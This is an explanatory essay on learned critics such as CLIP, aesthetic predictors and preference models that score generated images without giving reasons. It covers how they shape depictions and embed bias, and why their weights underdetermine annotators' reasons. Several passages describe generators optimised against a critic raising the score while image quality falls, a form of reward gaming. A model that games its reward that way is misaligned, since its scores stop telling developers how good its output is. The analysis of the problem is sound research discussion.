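# Learned critics that score generated work without giving reasons

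## What a learned critic is and which choices it takes over

A learned critic is a trained model that gives numerical scores to pictures or texts made by another program, the generator. Developers use the scores to decide which works to keep, which to show people, and which the generator should learn to imitate. Most critics give no reasons for their scores, even though the scores often determine how a person or place is depicted.

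Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021) described the problem in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, when the technique was new. Their program drew pictures for a typed phrase by randomly altering drawings and keeping the versions that an automated critic scored higher. Artists who worked with computers had mostly judged the results themselves and left the drawing to the machine. Here the artist supplied the phrase and the drawing method, and the critic's score determined much of what the phrase should look like. Fernando and colleagues called this "quite a thing to outsource". The score might reward depictions that the artist would find appalling, and the critic "provides no explanation" of why one depiction scored higher than another.

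Their pictures were rough abstractions, made as art. Image generators built for the general public now use the same arrangement, and the person typing the phrase probably does not know that a critic affected the result.

### What a request leaves open

A prompt, the text a user types to ask for a picture, never specifies everything the picture must show. "A nurse at work" specifies an occupation and an activity, but not the nurse's age, sex, skin colour or clothes, the setting, or whether the result is a photograph or a watercolour. Making the picture still requires decisions about most of these details. A representational choice is a decision about how to depict something that the prompt leaves unspecified.

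This differs from ordinary ambiguity. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) gives the example of "a picture of cricket", which could mean the insect or the game. The user presumably means one of them, and a system that draws the other has made a mistake. With "doctor talking to a nurse", there may be no misunderstanding to clear up. The phrase doesn't specify anyone's sex, and the paper warns that a model might draw a disproportionate number of male doctors and female nurses.

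Prompts for image generators leave out much more than who appears. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that an image of "a man counting money in a car" needs some country's banknotes and a steering wheel on one side or the other. What counts as breakfast, or as a pet, depends on where the scene takes place. Camera position also matters, because film-makers use low angles to make a subject look powerful. Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fill such gaps from correlations in its training data, so that "a boss addressing workers" may well come out as a man. They argue for this in a position paper and don't measure it. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) builds a dataset of prompts that deliberately omit details such as hair colour, the number of people and the time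 of day, to study how image generators fill them in.

The generator makes these choices first, and a critic takes them over by ranking the results. Suppose a generator draws "a nurse at work" as a woman half the time and as a man half the time, and a critic scores the women very slightly higher, all else equal. A service that draws four pictures and shows only the top scorer will show a man only when all four are men, which is one time in sixteen. A gap of any size in that direction has the same effect, even though nobody wrote a rule about nurses. Real candidates also differ in sharpness, lighting and errors such as extra fingers, which affect the score too, so the actual tilt would be weaker.

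As a remedy, Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that a system asked for "a boss" could return pictures of many different people. But a later step that keeps only the highest-scoring picture removes that variety.

### From picture to number

Most current image generators start from random noise and turn it, step by step, into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce as many candidates as the user wants.

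To score a candidate image, a critic typically first uses a neural network to turn it into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training gives similar images similar embeddings, so two beaches end up closer to each other than to a kitchen. A single number in the list rarely has a meaning anyone could name. A final calculation reduces the embedding to a single score. Different critics use different scales, so a score means little unless it is compared with others from the same critic.

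### Six kinds of critic

Critics differ mainly in their training data and inputs. The kinds are listed roughly in the order in which they became common in image generation, though they overlap in time.

The discriminator is one of two networks in a generative adversarial network, a 2014 design that trains them against each other. In the basic design, it takes an image without any text and learns to tell whether the image came from a chosen collection or from the other network, the generator. The generator learns to make images that are harder to distinguish from the collection. Fernando and colleagues observe that the artist's influence shifts to choosing the collection.

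A dual encoder takes a picture and a text, embeds each with its own network, and returns a high score when the two embeddings are similar. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *CLIP-CLOP*, Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues (2022) used it to steer a collage program and called it the "Critic", though they admitted that the analogy with art critics was crude. They report that CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs; the dual encoder behind the 2021 drawings learned from 1.8 billion captioned images. The blog AI Weirdness gives the example of comparing a food photograph's scores for "this is a pizza" and "this is a calzone" and taking the higher one as CLIP's answer. The score measures how well a picture fits a text, based on online captions whose writers weren't asked to rate the images.

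An aesthetic predictor is meant to supply that missing judgement. It learns from people's ratings of images to estimate how much viewers would like a new one. The widely used predictor from LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets, is a small addition on top of CLIP. As *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out, it takes only the picture as input, so an attractive image of the wrong thing can still score well.

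A preference model takes a prompt and an image, and is trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes its output as a single number calibrated on those pairs of preferred and rejected images. The common public models are PickScore, ImageReward and HPS. PickScore's data came from a web app where anonymous users typed their own prompts and picked the result they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated images on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them. Training sets have since grown, and Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the preference model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators.

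The reward model is the counterpart for text. It takes a request and one answer and returns a score. It learns from people's comparisons of two answers to the same request to score the preferred answer higher, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Papers on image generation use the term "reward model" much more loosely, for nearly any scorer in the pipeline, including CLIP.

A judge model is a general-purpose language model, or a vision-language model that also handles images, that a developer prompts to grade work. It needs no preference data of its own because its training on large amounts of text and images already lets it follow grading instructions. Its input is the work, those instructions, and usually the original request. Ban and colleagues used a language model to break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about what each image should contain. A judge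 then answered the questions for each new image, and the score was the share of yes answers. Judges can also write a rationale, but a plausible rationale may not identify what determined the grade.

### Where developers put the score to work

Abdel Magid and colleagues find that critics are used in making image generators to filter training data, select among finished outputs, guide optimisation, and evaluate the resulting systems.

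A learned critic can first help choose which images a generator is trained on. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) used an aesthetic scoring model to remove training images with "poor visual appeal", but tried to keep a range of realistic, artistic and design styles. *BlendFusion* (2026), which builds training data from computer-rendered scenes, offers an optional step that discards images below a threshold on CLIP's match score or on the LAION aesthetic predictor. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a judge model to score each image on aesthetics, technical quality, structural richness and fit to the prompt. It dropped images with missing or illegible text, then those that matched their descriptions poorly, then those with low aesthetic scores. About 45% of the images in two photograph collections remained, or about 24.5 million, though the aesthetic filter accounted for only part of the loss.

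A critic can also pick the best of several outputs after the user has typed a prompt. The usual method is best-of-N: generate N candidates, score them all, and return the top one. *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes versions with a scoring function and versions with a judge model. A larger N makes a high-scoring picture more likely but takes more computing, as *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) notes. A larger N also gives the critic more chances to pick according to its own biases. *Flash-BoN* (2026) reports that with ImageReward picking, the average winning score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat. The winners tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt said, though this observation comes from looking at examples, not from a count. A single score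 is a poor guide to repairs because it gives little information about which part of the prompt a picture failed to meet, a criticism *EPIC* (2026) makes of this whole family of methods.

Steering, generally called reward optimisation, changes what the generator produces by adjusting either the generator or its inputs. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes a batch of pictures, the critic scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the high scorers. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) lists several related methods meant to move a generator towards outputs a critic scores highly, including fine-tuning (further training) on samples that passed a check. *CRAFT* (2026) uses this kind of fine-tuning. Its developers generated images for 10,000 prompts and for rewritten versions of them, then used HPS, PickScore and an aesthetic score together to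 choose which images the generator would learn from, so filtering was part of the steering. Steering can also leave the generator unchanged and adjust the starting noise until the score rises.

A critic's errors matter more in steering than in picking, because the generator can drift towards whatever the critic overrates. Ban and colleagues trained an open image generator, FLUX.2-dev, against their own preference model alone, and separately against PickScore. In both cases the score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell.

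Of the four jobs, ranking systems against each other is the least visible, because the score goes into a table and users never see it. In a typical case, *RubricRL* (2025) trained its generators with a different kind of critic, then ran an aesthetic predictor over the outputs. It offered the higher average, 5.36 against 4.96 for one of the models, as evidence that training had also improved the look of the pictures. People can do this job instead. On the Arena leaderboard, users vote between two pictures without knowing which system made which, and the final FLUX.2-dev of Ban and colleagues, trained with extra checks against exploits, scored 69 rating points above the original. However, the preference model that helped train it had learned from votes on the same leaderboard, so much of the training signal came from the same crowd that judged the result.

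### One request, start to finish

*WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team on an image generator meant for WeChat's consumer services, is detailed enough to follow "a nurse at work" through most of the process.

The developers began with about 5 billion images and kept about 0.6 billion. Checks for resolution, blur, duplicates and unsafe content removed much of the rest. The developers also trained an aesthetic scorer on comparisons made by people or by other models, and used its scores to choose high-quality subsets and to mix the training data. For example, a well-lit studio portrait of a nurse would probably score higher than a dim phone snapshot of a nurse in a crowded ward.

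Reinforcement learning then steered the model, using four trained critics to score each picture for fit to the prompt, aesthetics, any lettering in the image, and whether it looked natural or synthetic. The critic for fit checks a picture against criteria drawn from the prompt, so if the prompt omits the nurse's age, it should have no criterion for age. The aesthetic critic has more room to judge such details because its makers trained it to compare "overall visual appeal", which could include a face, a body or a uniform, as well as composition, lighting, colour and texture. The developers gave the aesthetic score extra weight for portrait prompts.

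Suppose an app built on the finished generator generates four pictures of a nurse for each request and shows only the one with the highest preference score. The user never sees the other three. Someone comparing image generators might submit the winning picture to a benchmark such as PRISM-Bench, which appears in Tencent's report. A vision-language model then grades the picture, and the grade counts towards the system's ranking. If the user posts the picture online, a crawler may collect it for the next generator's training pool, where another aesthetic score will help determine whether it stays.

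## Why a score gives no reasons

Anyone with a copy of a critic can repeat every step of the calculation behind a score, but this doesn't give them a reason in the ordinary sense, such as "the light is good" or "the nurse looks kind". That is partly because the calculation is so large, and partly because the data that developers train critics on contains no reasons.

### Three calculations

A dual encoder such as CLIP compares the embeddings of a text and a picture. One can think of each embedding as an arrow pointing in some direction, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

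cosine = (t · p) / (|t| |p|)

Here t is the text's embedding and p is the picture's. The dot product t · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |t| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows. If embeddings had only two numbers, with the text at (4, 3) and the picture at (3, 4), the dot product would be 12 + 12 = 24, both arrows would have length 5, and the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. A second picture at (0, 5) would score 15/25, or 0.60, so the critic would rank the first one higher. Real embeddings are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

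Training determines where the image and caption vectors point. Developers trained the dual encoder described in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* by adjusting both networks so that an image scored high with its own caption and low with a mismatched one. They used captions from the internet with very little filtering. Each example shows only that a caption accompanied an image. Someone who captioned a photo "nurse on a night shift" didn't record which part of the photo made the caption apt.

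The second calculation works on the picture alone. A linear layer takes the image embedding e, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w · e + b

If e is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8), w is (2, 1, 3) and b is 4, the score is 1 − 0.2 + 2.4 + 4 = 7.2. The LAION aesthetic predictor has this form. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) reports fitting it to people's ratings of how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the predicted ratings are close to the real ones. Unlike a caption, a rating is a judgement of the picture. But a person who gives a photo of a dog on a beach a 7 may have liked the dog, the beach or the evening light, and the rating doesn't show which.

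Preference models and reward models learn from choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry rule, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function r is the critic, a network that gives each work a score. The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the critic gave to the winning work. The penalty is 0.13 if the critic gave the winner 0.88, and 2.13 if it gave the winner 0.12. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

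Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained their preference model on comparisons between images. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt and 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts in total. They also rated the images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Those ratings would have narrowed down what they disliked about a losing image, but the training formula uses only which of two images ranked higher. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, apply the same formula to text. They point out that a person comparing two answers may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the model gets a single signal that doesn't separate them.

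That signal carries at most one bit of information, as much as a single yes-or-no answer, according to *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026).

The rule also uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of its predictions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one could even add a different amount for each prompt and the scores would fit the choices just as well. If a picture of a nurse scores 1.2 and a picture of a beach, made for a different prompt, scores 0.9, the comparisons used to train the critic give no grounds for calling the nurse the better picture.

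### Choices that fit several reasons

A single choice doesn't contain a reason, and many choices together may not reveal one either. Even if people keep picking the sharper picture, they may be choosing it for something other than its sharpness.

Suppose a preference model scores a picture using only two features, how sharp it is and how much it looks like a European street scene, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. Suppose also that the winning picture in every training pair has exactly one unit more of each feature, perhaps because most of the people with good cameras were photographing European streets. The winner's score then exceeds the loser's by the sum of the two weights, whatever the individual weights are.

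Three critics with very different weights fit these choices equally well. A critic with weights (2, 0) rewards only sharpness, one with (1, 1) rewards sharpness and European streets equally, and one with (0, 2) rewards only European streets. All three give the winner a lead of 2, so each predicts the recorded choice with probability 0.88.

Suppose the next pair is a crisp photograph of a street in Lagos (A) and a slightly blurred one of a street in Lyon (B). A has one more unit of the sharpness feature, and B has one more unit of the European street scene feature. A's score minus B's is therefore the weight on sharpness minus the weight on European street scenes.

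| Weights (sharpness, European street) | Probability that the winner wins, training pairs | Probability that the Lagos picture wins, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Developers usually check a critic by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of choices it gets right among pairs they set aside before training. If the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, all three critics score 100%, and a million more such pairs wouldn't separate them. Weights of (5, −3) also add up to 2, so a critic that marks European streets down heavily would pass the same check.

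In this example, the weights the developer ends up with depend mostly on their random starting values. The two features always differ by the same amount, so each step of basic training changes both weights equally, and any initial gap between them remains at the end. Training would also keep pushing the sum of the weights beyond 2, because the pattern has no exceptions, but we assume the developer stops it there. Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which would pull the result towards (1, 1). Neither the random start nor the penalty is related to why the annotators chose as they did.

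Real critics have thousands of overlapping features and noisier data, so the tie is rarely exact, but researchers have found the same pattern in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models for text and found nearly the same accuracy on data like the training data. On other data their scores diverged, and they diverged more when the underlying language models had started their own training from different random seeds. The annotations were the same across those runs, so they can't account for the disagreement.

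A learned critic can have high test accuracy and still reward the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) identifies three tasks in which models trained on preferences often did this, despite test accuracy as high as 99.5%. Agents trained on those rewards scored well on the learned reward but badly on the true one. Some of the problems went away when the researchers removed input features that merely correlated with success, which is good evidence that the models had been relying on them.

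Hwang and colleagues give a case almost identical to the street example. An annotator wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one. A model can fit those choices perfectly by rewarding red, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. To address this, the researchers collect a short written reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". They turn the reason into an embedding and split the representation of the robot's behaviour into a part that lines up with it and a part that doesn't. Training then encourages the model to use the first part to predict the choice. When features that had appeared together were separated in their robot tasks, accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the methods they compared against. Those tasks are much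 simpler than judging pictures, but the improvement suggests that the written reasons supplied information the comparisons lacked.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many models reach almost identical accuracy while making conflicting predictions about the same cases. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The paper also cites earlier work in which conflicting predictions about people disproportionately affected members of minority groups.

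### When choices would be enough

Choices can sometimes reveal what drives them. In the street example, adding one more kind of pair would be enough. Suppose annotators compare the Lagos and Lyon pictures many times and pick Lagos 88% of the time. The first weight minus the second must then be 2, and their sum is already known to be 2, so the weights are (2, 0).

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the statistics of cause and effect to work out general conditions under which annotators' choices determine the differences between scores. The main condition is that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always appear together, no method can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data. Another condition is that no hidden trait of the annotators affects both which comparisons they see and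 what they prefer. The remaining conditions are more technical.

The condition about annotators fails easily. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and like detailed answers full of jargon. A model trained on their choices could learn to score jargon highly for everyone, even though it only suits the experts. The risk arises whenever people write their own prompts and then judge the results, as they did for PickScore.

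Covering every combination of features is harder still for pictures, because nobody has a complete list of the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, tests a system on tasks that involve moving objects on a table, with a small set of known features. The system uses a diagnosis of which features the earlier data left unsettled and asks people about those, with an explanation that draws their attention to them. In simulation and with real users, it recovered the right reward faster than standard questioning did. However, an error in the diagnosis would carry through to the questions, and no system could ask about a feature missing from its list, such as "looks like a European street".

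Even a complete set of comparisons would show only which features affect people's choices, not why. Two annotators might both favour Lyon, one because she grew up there and the other because he thinks its streets look the way streets should.

### Why reading the weights does not help

In the street example, anyone could read the critic's weights (0, 2) and know what it rewards, because the two features have names, unlike the numbers in a real embedding.

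The dual encoder from the start of this section shows why. Its text was at (4, 3) and its two pictures at (3, 4) and (0, 5). Rotating all three arrows by a quarter turn moves them to (−3, 4), (−4, 3) and (−5, 0). Every number changes, but the angles between the arrows don't, so the scores are still 0.96 and 0.60. Training rewards or penalises only the scores, so it can't favour one set of numbers over the other. Even if the first number tracked sharpness, a rotation could spread sharpness over several numbers without changing the critic's scores. The same holds for a linear layer if its weights rotate with the embedding.

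Features also overlap, because an embedding of several hundred numbers has to distinguish far more than several hundred things, including objects, materials, places, moods and camera angles, and their directions can't all be perpendicular. Features that often appear together in the data also tend to have similar directions. Suppose that making a picture one unit sharper moves its embedding by (1, 0), and making it one unit more European moves it by (0.8, 0.6). A critic with weights (2, 0) adds 2 points for the first change and 1.6 for the second, even though its weights point exactly in the sharpness direction. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a few active features, are one attempt to separate such directions.

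The formula w · e + b is simple, but it only shows how the score depends on the embedding e. The embedding is the output of a large network and depends on millions of learned numbers.

Fernando and colleagues found out which marks mattered in one of their drawings of an apple by removing marks and checking the score, without looking at any weights. The stem and the red top mattered, as expected, but so did two purple marks to the left of the apple that had no obvious connection with it. The test could not show what the marks contributed.

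An explanation found for one critic may not apply to another, either. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that explanations of models with about equal accuracy often conflict over which features mattered. Even a correct account of why PickScore gave a picture a high score could therefore be wrong for another critic that also scored it highly.

### What publishing the weights would fix

People often call a critic a "black box" without saying why it is opaque. In a 2016 paper, Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of the model itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts her argument that choosing the right remedy requires telling them apart.

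Secrecy means that a company or government keeps the system to itself. Publishing a critic's weights removes most of this secrecy, but the developer can still withhold who rated the pictures and what instructions they had. An image service can also decline to say which critic it uses.

Lack of technical knowledge is a different obstacle. An illustrator who wants to know why her prompts keep producing the same face can't use a file of several hundred million numbers, although publishing the weights lets someone with the skills run tests for her. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* suggests regulation and education for the first two obstacles and treats the third as inherent to machine learning.

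Publishing a model doesn't remove the difficulties of its scale and form, even for an expert. *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?* (2017) argues that open-source code addresses secrecy but not the mismatch between a model's mathematics and the way people interpret meaning. The best substitute for reasons it offers is more effort to test the model for bias.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* draws on work by the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who divides this last kind of opacity in two. Inference opacity means that experts can't tell by inspection why an input leads to an output. Training opacity means that they can't tell how the training data led to the weights, partly because the weights can depend on the order of the examples. Publishing a critic's weights and all its ratings would not remove either kind of opacity.

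The street example doesn't fit under any of these headings. Nothing in it is secret, the mathematics is school arithmetic, and the critic has only two weights. Someone who reads (0, 2) knows exactly why the critic prefers Lyon. But they can't tell from the weights or the training pairs whether the annotators also preferred European streets or just sharp photographs. Better tools for looking inside critics would help explain why a critic prefers something, but not why the annotators did.

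Developers could also overstate how hard a score is to explain. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, since opacity can help the people who deploy a system avoid accountability. Those people chose how opaque the system would be when they chose the model. The paper adds that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that useful disclosure is often possible even when a full explanation isn't. Without interpreting a critic's weights, for example, a developer could disclose the question the raters answered, the countries they lived in, and the average scores of otherwise similar pictures of men and women.

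Oprea and Bâra made reward models for text less opaque by giving them four named inputs alongside the usual embedding: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the request. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the ordinary models stayed below 0.74 and the best of the extended ones reached 0.84, so the more readable design was also more accurate here. It is still only partly readable, because much of the score runs through the embedding and the named inputs interact with it.

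### If the critic predicts people well

A respectable reply to all of this is that a critic only has to predict what people will like, and if it does that well, it doesn't need reasons. Philosophers have a general version of this argument, called computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes it as the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results because it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they understand how.

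Despite the street example, this reply still holds in one kind of case. Suppose the sharp pictures on a photo-sharing site keep coming from people photographing European streets, as they did in the training data. The three critics pick the same winner every time, so the site's owner has no practical reason to care which one she has and would learn nothing useful from an explanation.

It is not obvious what counts as predicting people "well". ImageReward picked the image that annotators preferred in 65.14% of its test comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. A critic can thus match a typical annotator and still be wrong on about a third of the comparisons, and critics with quite different tastes could get the same score.

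The reply fails when the new pictures stop resembling the old ones. Once users in Lagos start uploading sharp photographs, the three critics give 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 for the same pair, and at most one can be right. The owner's earlier measurement of reliability was correct, but it covered only pairs where the features occurred together.

Training a generator on the score causes the same trouble, even without new users. A generator trained against the (0, 2) critic can raise its score by making any street look more European, but not by making it sharper. It will therefore produce combinations that the annotators never compared. *Helping or Herding?* found that disagreement between reward models tended to grow during this kind of training, and that the resulting language model was closely tuned to the particular reward model used. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a weak guarantee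 for a critic used this way.

The critic's reply can also fall short when the critic is entirely right. Suppose the annotators really did prefer European streets, and 88% of users do too. The (0, 2) critic then predicts people's preferences very well, but that accuracy doesn't settle whether an image service should answer "a busy street" with a picture of Lyon every time.

Better tests would solve the Lagos problem without requiring anyone to read the critic's weights. Testers could collect pairs in which judging by sharpness and judging by setting lead to different choices, and measure reliability on those. But to decide which features to separate, they need some idea of the reasons that might be behind the choices. A tester who had only thought about sharpness would have no reason to include the street in Lagos.

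## Image-text matching models as critics of pictures

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando and colleagues used a dual encoder as the only judge of a very long drawing competition. By looking at the winners, they learned some of what the encoder rewards without building any test pairs.

### A drawing competition with one judge

The drawing program starts from a list of 10 to 100 entries, each of ten numbers. In the simpler version, each entry becomes one brush stroke. Some of the numbers have fixed meanings, such as where the stroke begins, how many lines it has and whether its paint is transparent. Another number determines which of several small neural networks turns the entry into lines with a colour, a thickness and an angle.

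The full version adds a level. Each entry describes an object, one network expands the object into strokes, and another expands each stroke into lines. Fernando and colleagues call this a visual grammar. An object's shape is separate from its position, so the program can repeat one bird across the canvas for a phrase like "a flock of birds". The program does not respond to what is already on the canvas.

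All the numbers are random at first. The computer then runs 100,000 tournaments, each between two drawings. The dual encoder scores both against the phrase, and a slightly altered copy of the higher scorer replaces the lower one. An alteration might slightly change a colour or add a whole object. The search uses the critic's scores only to rank the two drawings.

The critic scores each drawing from a 224 by 224 pixel version. It turns this version into a list of 512 numbers and compares that list with the phrase's list using cosine similarity. People can view the finished drawing at a much higher resolution, but the extra detail doesn't affect the score.

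Fernando and colleagues say that a picture's style comes mostly from the drawing program and its content mostly from the critic. The artist still decides which finished pictures to keep.

### When scores rose and pictures got worse

In one run for the word "scream", the drawings at first became more recognisable. The score then kept rising while the drawings looked less and less like a scream to the researchers. They suspected "pathological overfitting", meaning that the drawings had begun to score well because of quirks in the critic. From then on they randomly distorted each drawing before scoring it, as if photographed from a slightly different angle, so that a pattern had to survive the distortion to score well.

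The problem was much worse when the program could set individual pixels. It then found images that scored highly but looked nothing like the subject to a person. Building pictures from strokes therefore gave them a style and also limited what the program could exploit. The evidence about "scream" is thin, though, because it comes from a single run viewed only by the people who built the system.

The mark-removal test on the drawing of an apple, which turned up two unexplained purple marks, is also hard to interpret. The paper shows the ten marks whose removal lowered the score the most. The main text describes them as an apple with a stem, but the caption describes an apple tree, in which the main apple mattered most, followed by some leaves and then the trunk. The drops in score are exact, but a person has to judge what each mark depicts, which is partly guesswork in a picture this abstract.

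Removing marks one at a time can also miss some that matter. If either of two red patches is enough to make the drawing score as an apple, removing just one barely lowers the score, so both look unimportant.

### Self-portraits, nurses and tigers

When Fernando and colleagues asked for a "self-portrait", most of the results were white men. Pictures of nurses and doctors tended to reproduce the biases in web pictures of those professions. The paper gives no counts and doesn't explain how anyone decided that a face made of brush strokes was white or male. The drawing program may also have contributed to these results. Running it with several different critics would have helped separate its influence from the critic's, but the researchers tried other dual encoders, including CLIP, without comparing them systematically.

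Fernando, who is also a painter and printmaker, had become fond of the pictures generated for "Tiger in the Jungle". He concluded that much of the critic's influence on them must have come from Henri Rousseau, whose painting of a tiger in a tropical storm Fernando had known since childhood. A friend then told him that Rousseau had never left France. Fernando was born in Sri Lanka, but if he was right about the influence, the jungle in his pictures came largely from a Frenchman's idea of one, by way of a critic trained on web captions.

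He may have been right, but this was one person recognising a favourite painting. A tiger in a jungle is orange and black against green, whoever paints it, and some earlier runs on this subject had captured little beyond the scene's colours and general texture. Testing his claim would require a critic trained without Rousseau's pictures, or at least a comparison with many other paintings of tigers.

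Fernando then reversed the phrase. "Jungle in the Tiger" reminded him of leaving Sri Lanka at the age of four and daydreaming about the tropics in the bath at the old psychiatric hospitals where his family lived. He ran the system sixteen times and kept every result. The pictures resembled 1950s pulp film posters and reflected none of his memories, but he loved them for at least a couple of days. He also found them more varied than the results for the original phrase. That would make sense if a phrase associated with a famous image leads different runs towards that image, and an unfamiliar phrase allows more variation.

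Fernando and colleagues suggest that a rare subject such as "black virgin and child" is likely to be harder for a critic to score than a common one, so pictures of it will be worse on average and a designer may not attempt it. They didn't test this. If they are right, an audit of finished pictures could easily miss the problem, because the affected pictures would never have been made.

### How captions make some pictures better matches

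Training on captions is enough to produce preferences like these. Suppose that half of all web photographs of people show women, but 90% of those with "nurse" in the caption do. With unlimited data and a very flexible network, the score would depend on how common a kind of picture is with this caption, divided by how common it is overall. This ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, for women and 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, for men.

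An image-text matching model scores a picture of a woman as a better match for "nurse" than a picture of a man, even though a male nurse is just as much a nurse. This bias can arise without any caption writer believing that nurses should be women, if the photographs they described mostly showed female nurses.

If 60% of the nurse pictures showed women, the ratios would be 1.2 and 0.8. The gap is much smaller, but keeping only the top-scoring picture can still turn a modest majority in the captions into nearly uniform output.

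The ratio also shows that the best match isn't simply the most common kind of picture. A stethoscope raises the "nurse" score a lot because it is rare in other pictures, while a blue sky raises it little because blue skies are common in photographs of all sorts.

Fernando and colleagues concluded more broadly that their system "can only revert to the mean". They thought it might find new styles of shading or new ways to draw a face concisely, but not a new convention of depiction, such as the map once was. They didn't try retraining a dual encoder on the system's own drawings, but as a thought experiment they expected that the encoder would gain no new representational ability and that the system would probably degenerate into a few common images.

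### Artists who used the associations

Many artists took up CLIP in 2021 because of these associations. *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI* (Elliott, 2022) describes how they steered image generators by adding words to a prompt, such as "watercolor" for a painterly effect. The Moscow-based artist Vadim Epstein often used the word "epic" and added the names of artists such as Dalí, Klimt and Giger. Such names presumably work because web captions pair them with pictures in a recognisable style, so the name of an artist whom few captions mention would be much less useful.

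Mirowski and colleagues wanted artists to control more than the text prompt. They complained that users of popular image apps had little choice in how a concept looked and couldn't control the cultural references that came with it. In their collage program, CLIP-CLOP, the artist first supplies image patches, such as photographs of animals or pieces of a broken plate. The program scatters these over a canvas, then moves, rotates, stretches and recolours them to raise CLIP's score for the artist's prompt.

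Unlike the drawing tournaments, this process uses the gradient of the score, which measures how a small change to each patch would affect the score. Because the gradient can't show which patch to swap for another, the program can also work on several collages at once and, every 100 steps, compare two and replace the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other.

The artist can also divide the canvas into nine overlapping regions, each with its own prompt, while a tenth critic scores the whole picture. For a landscape, this lets the artist put a sun in one part of the sky and a moon in another. The artist can pause the program at any point, rearrange patches by hand and start it again.

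The results included bulls made of tree leaves and faces made of fruit. An artist who supplies only leaves decides what the bull is made of, but CLIP's score still determines which arrangements count as a bull. If the artist moves a patch and restarts the program, the program may move it again. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's training data carries cultural biases, but they didn't measure whether choosing the patches reduced those biases, or study how other artists used the program. Their argument that it gives artists more control therefore rests on its design and their own examples.

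### Neurons for people, places and ideas

In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of individual neurons in the CLIP models of that time. Each neuron computes one of the many numbers that the network produces while turning a picture into an embedding. The researchers looked at the photographs that gave each neuron its highest values, generated images designed to raise those values further, and tested pictures of written words.

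Many neurons responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". The researchers could interpret 38 of the 50 neurons they sampled from one late layer. Another nine responded to several apparently unrelated things, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the remaining three.

Goh and colleagues studied a neuron for Donald Trump more closely, labelling about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that produced the highest values were related to him. The neuron also responded, but more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence, while pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags produced values below zero.

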